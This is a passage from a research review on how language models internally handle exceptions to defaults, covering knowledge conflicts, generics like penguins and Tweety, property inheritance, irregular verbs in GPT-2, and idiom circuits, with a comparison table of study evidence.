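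Attention heads haven't provided a stable override either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments by Li and colleagues (2025) in which "context heads" and "memory heads" could switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. The combined effect of several interventions also differed from the sum of their separate effects. A head that promotes the stored answer in one set of prompts may therefore play a different role in another. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) guards against part of this problem by choosing heads on a small sample of questions about capital cities and testing them on the rest.

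Studies of conflict also need a control with an irrelevant prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that six models changed their usual answers in more than 60% of cases when a passage came before the question, whether or not the passage was relevant. For example, a passage about medieval poetry might change the answer to a question about a film director. A changed answer after "Paris is the capital of Italy" may therefore have little to do with the contradiction.

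*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) notes that earlier work found directions that can control whether a model relies on context or memory, but did not establish whether unedited models use them. The paper estimates a direction for a source's authority from prompts in which the source agrees with the stored fact. It then swaps values along this direction between high-authority and low-authority prompts in which the two conflict. The data used to find the direction therefore excludes the exceptions used to test it, as the six-step test also requires.

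### Reasoning about birds that don't fly

Researchers have mostly studied exceptions to generics by testing models' answers. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested 28 models on 20 patterns of inference. In one pattern, the Penguin Principle, which is based on the Tweety example, the model is given the premises that birds fly, that penguins don't, and that Tweety is both a bird and a penguin. It should infer that Tweety can't fly, because information about the narrower kind takes priority. Several of the best models did well across the patterns, but results varied widely. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points in models that had scored above 75% without it. Most models had trouble distinguishing a default conclusion from a certain one, or treated "birds fly" as if it meant "all birds fly". The paper cites 2024 studies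 by Allaway and colleagues and by Leidinger and colleagues, which found that models only partly adjust their conclusions about generics when they receive new information.

A correct answer about Tweety doesn't show how the model represents the exception. The model might infer that Tweety flies and then override that inference, or it might use only the sentence about penguins and have nothing to override. Other patterns can rule out some shortcuts. In the Nixon Diamond, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and by default Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Neither default takes priority, so no conclusion follows, and a model that copies the last relevant sentence will get this wrong. But even passing every such test wouldn't show whether the model has an active "flies" signal when it answers about Tweety.

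Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret, because a model that answers that penguins fly may lack the exception or may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to Gemma's activations, the model refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player, although its weights still contained whatever it had learned about him.

### Do atypical members inherit properties?

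Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, studied the internal workings of models as they extended a property from a category to its members. They used questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The invented word prevents the model from relying on stored facts. The correct answer depends only on whether robins are birds, but the model's answer can also depend on how similar robins are to birds. On a measure based on human judgements, bees are more similar to birds in general (0.92) than penguins are (0.82).

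All four models usually extended the property to members of the category, even dissimilar ones, but were more confident when the member was similar. Rodriguez and colleagues then used distributed alignment search to find a subspace for "B is a kind of A". Swapping its contents between two questions had the predicted effect in 80–85% of cases. The rate fell to 63–67% on a harder test with dissimilar members, such as penguins, and similar non-members, such as bees. When similarity was measured from text, the rate fell by only 3–5 points. The researchers conclude that the models' representations of category membership and similarity are entangled, though part of the drop may come from the models' mistakes on the harder questions.

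If similarity affects inheritance, a penguin could fail to inherit "flies" without any penguin feature, because it is unlike most birds. But similarity alone would also lower the model's confidence that penguins have feathers. To get both answers right, a model needs something specific to flying. Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments can't identify it because they used invented properties, for which the models have no stored exceptions. Repeating the search with "can fly" and "has feathers" would test whether penguins keep the general category signal when only one of the two properties applies.

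### Irregular verbs in GPT-2

There is little evidence about how language models process irregular verbs internally. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* searched for the attention heads that GPT-2 Small needs to choose the right verb form. For ordinary verbs after a single name, 12 of the 144 heads gave 65% accuracy, close to the full model's 70%. For irregular verbs, the search selected 97 heads, which gave 82% accuracy, compared with 93% for the full model. The paper suggests that irregular verbs require word-specific knowledge spread over many heads.

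The larger circuit is weak evidence for a distributed override. The paper's example of an irregular choice is "eats" or "eat", but this is regular agreement, since "eat" is irregular only in forms such as "ate". Adding a word such as "Surprisingly" to the start of an ordinary sentence also increased the number of heads to 82. Much of the increase may therefore be unrelated to irregularity. The search covered only attention heads, and the feed-forward blocks may supply the irregular forms.

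### Idioms and their literal meanings

Idioms are exceptions to the rule that the meaning of a phrase follows from its words. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied 245 idioms in Llama 3.2 1B and checked the main results in other models. It used unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Continuing with "old" or "sick" fits the figurative meaning, while "angry" or "mad" fits the literal one.

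The researchers ablated one block at a time by replacing its outputs at the words of the idiom with average values. Ablating the attention block in layer 1 lowered the total probability of figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of literal ones by 0.16. Ablating blocks after layer 3 had little effect. The early layers therefore help override the literal answer, which partly returns without the override. The same ablations did less harm to ordinary sentences with similar meanings, except in the very first layer.

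Oh and colleagues also copied activations from the selected attention heads and early feed-forward blocks into sentences such as "He would kick the container because he was so". This raised the probability of figurative continuations by 0.17 on average, while copying from random components had almost no effect. The increase varied greatly between idioms, with a standard deviation of 0.49.

The literal meaning of an idiom persists alongside the figurative one. According to Oh and colleagues, one pathway runs through the word after the idiom and favours the figurative meaning, while a more direct pathway to the final position favours the literal one. But they deliberately chose idioms with plausible literal meanings. Keeping both readings of "kick the bucket" is useful because the phrase is sometimes meant literally, whereas keeping "goed" available as an alternative to "went" is much less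 useful.

*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) offers some evidence on whether individual idioms have their own directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the activations for "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy" became more similar in the early layers. By layer 4, their cosine similarity was about 0.6, compared with less than 0.45 for variants such as "a slice of cake". Gomes then replaced the values passed between components with those from the variants to see which connections the figurative meaning required.

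Some attention heads were important for many idioms, but each idiom used a different direction in those heads. An attention head takes the dot product of a query vector from one word and a key vector from another to set how much information passes between them. Different directions for "piece of cake" and "kicked the bucket" could mean that each idiom has its own trigger within a shared mechanism. Ordinary phrases might also produce different directions, simply because they contain different words. Comparing idioms with common literal phrases, such as "bar of soap", would show whether this pattern is specific to idioms.

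### How directly these studies test exceptions

The studies differ in whether they checked the default signal on exceptions, tested for a dedicated override, or relied on a learned dictionary.

| Case | Persistence of the default signal | Dedicated override | Depends on a learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known entities, Claude 3.5 Haiku | tested with latents: weaker or absent | for a broad class, with partial causal support | yes |
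| Known and unknown entities, Gemma 2 | not tested separately | class-wide directions that also affect recall | yes, for the original result |
| Refusal, Qwen3-1.7B | only indirectly: an opposite push restores attempts to answer | direction controls the opening words | no, a probe gives a similar effect |
| Prompt against stored fact, entropy neurons | not tested | no, the effect is very small | no |
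| Generics | not tested | not tested | no, answers only |
| Property inheritance | members tested with invented properties only | not tested | no |
| Irregular verbs, GPT-2 | not tested | not shown | no |
| Idioms | tested: the literal meaning remains available | shared heads, possibly with a direction for each idiom | no |

There is therefore little direct evidence on natural exceptions. None of these studies tests both whether the default persists and whether it has a dedicated override for a single exception such as "penguin" or "went". For "went", an experimenter could use only regular verbs to estimate a direction that promotes "-ed" forms, then check whether that direction is active just before the model produces "went". If it is, ablating a candidate override should make the model more likely to produce "goed", without changing the past tense of "sing" or "walk".
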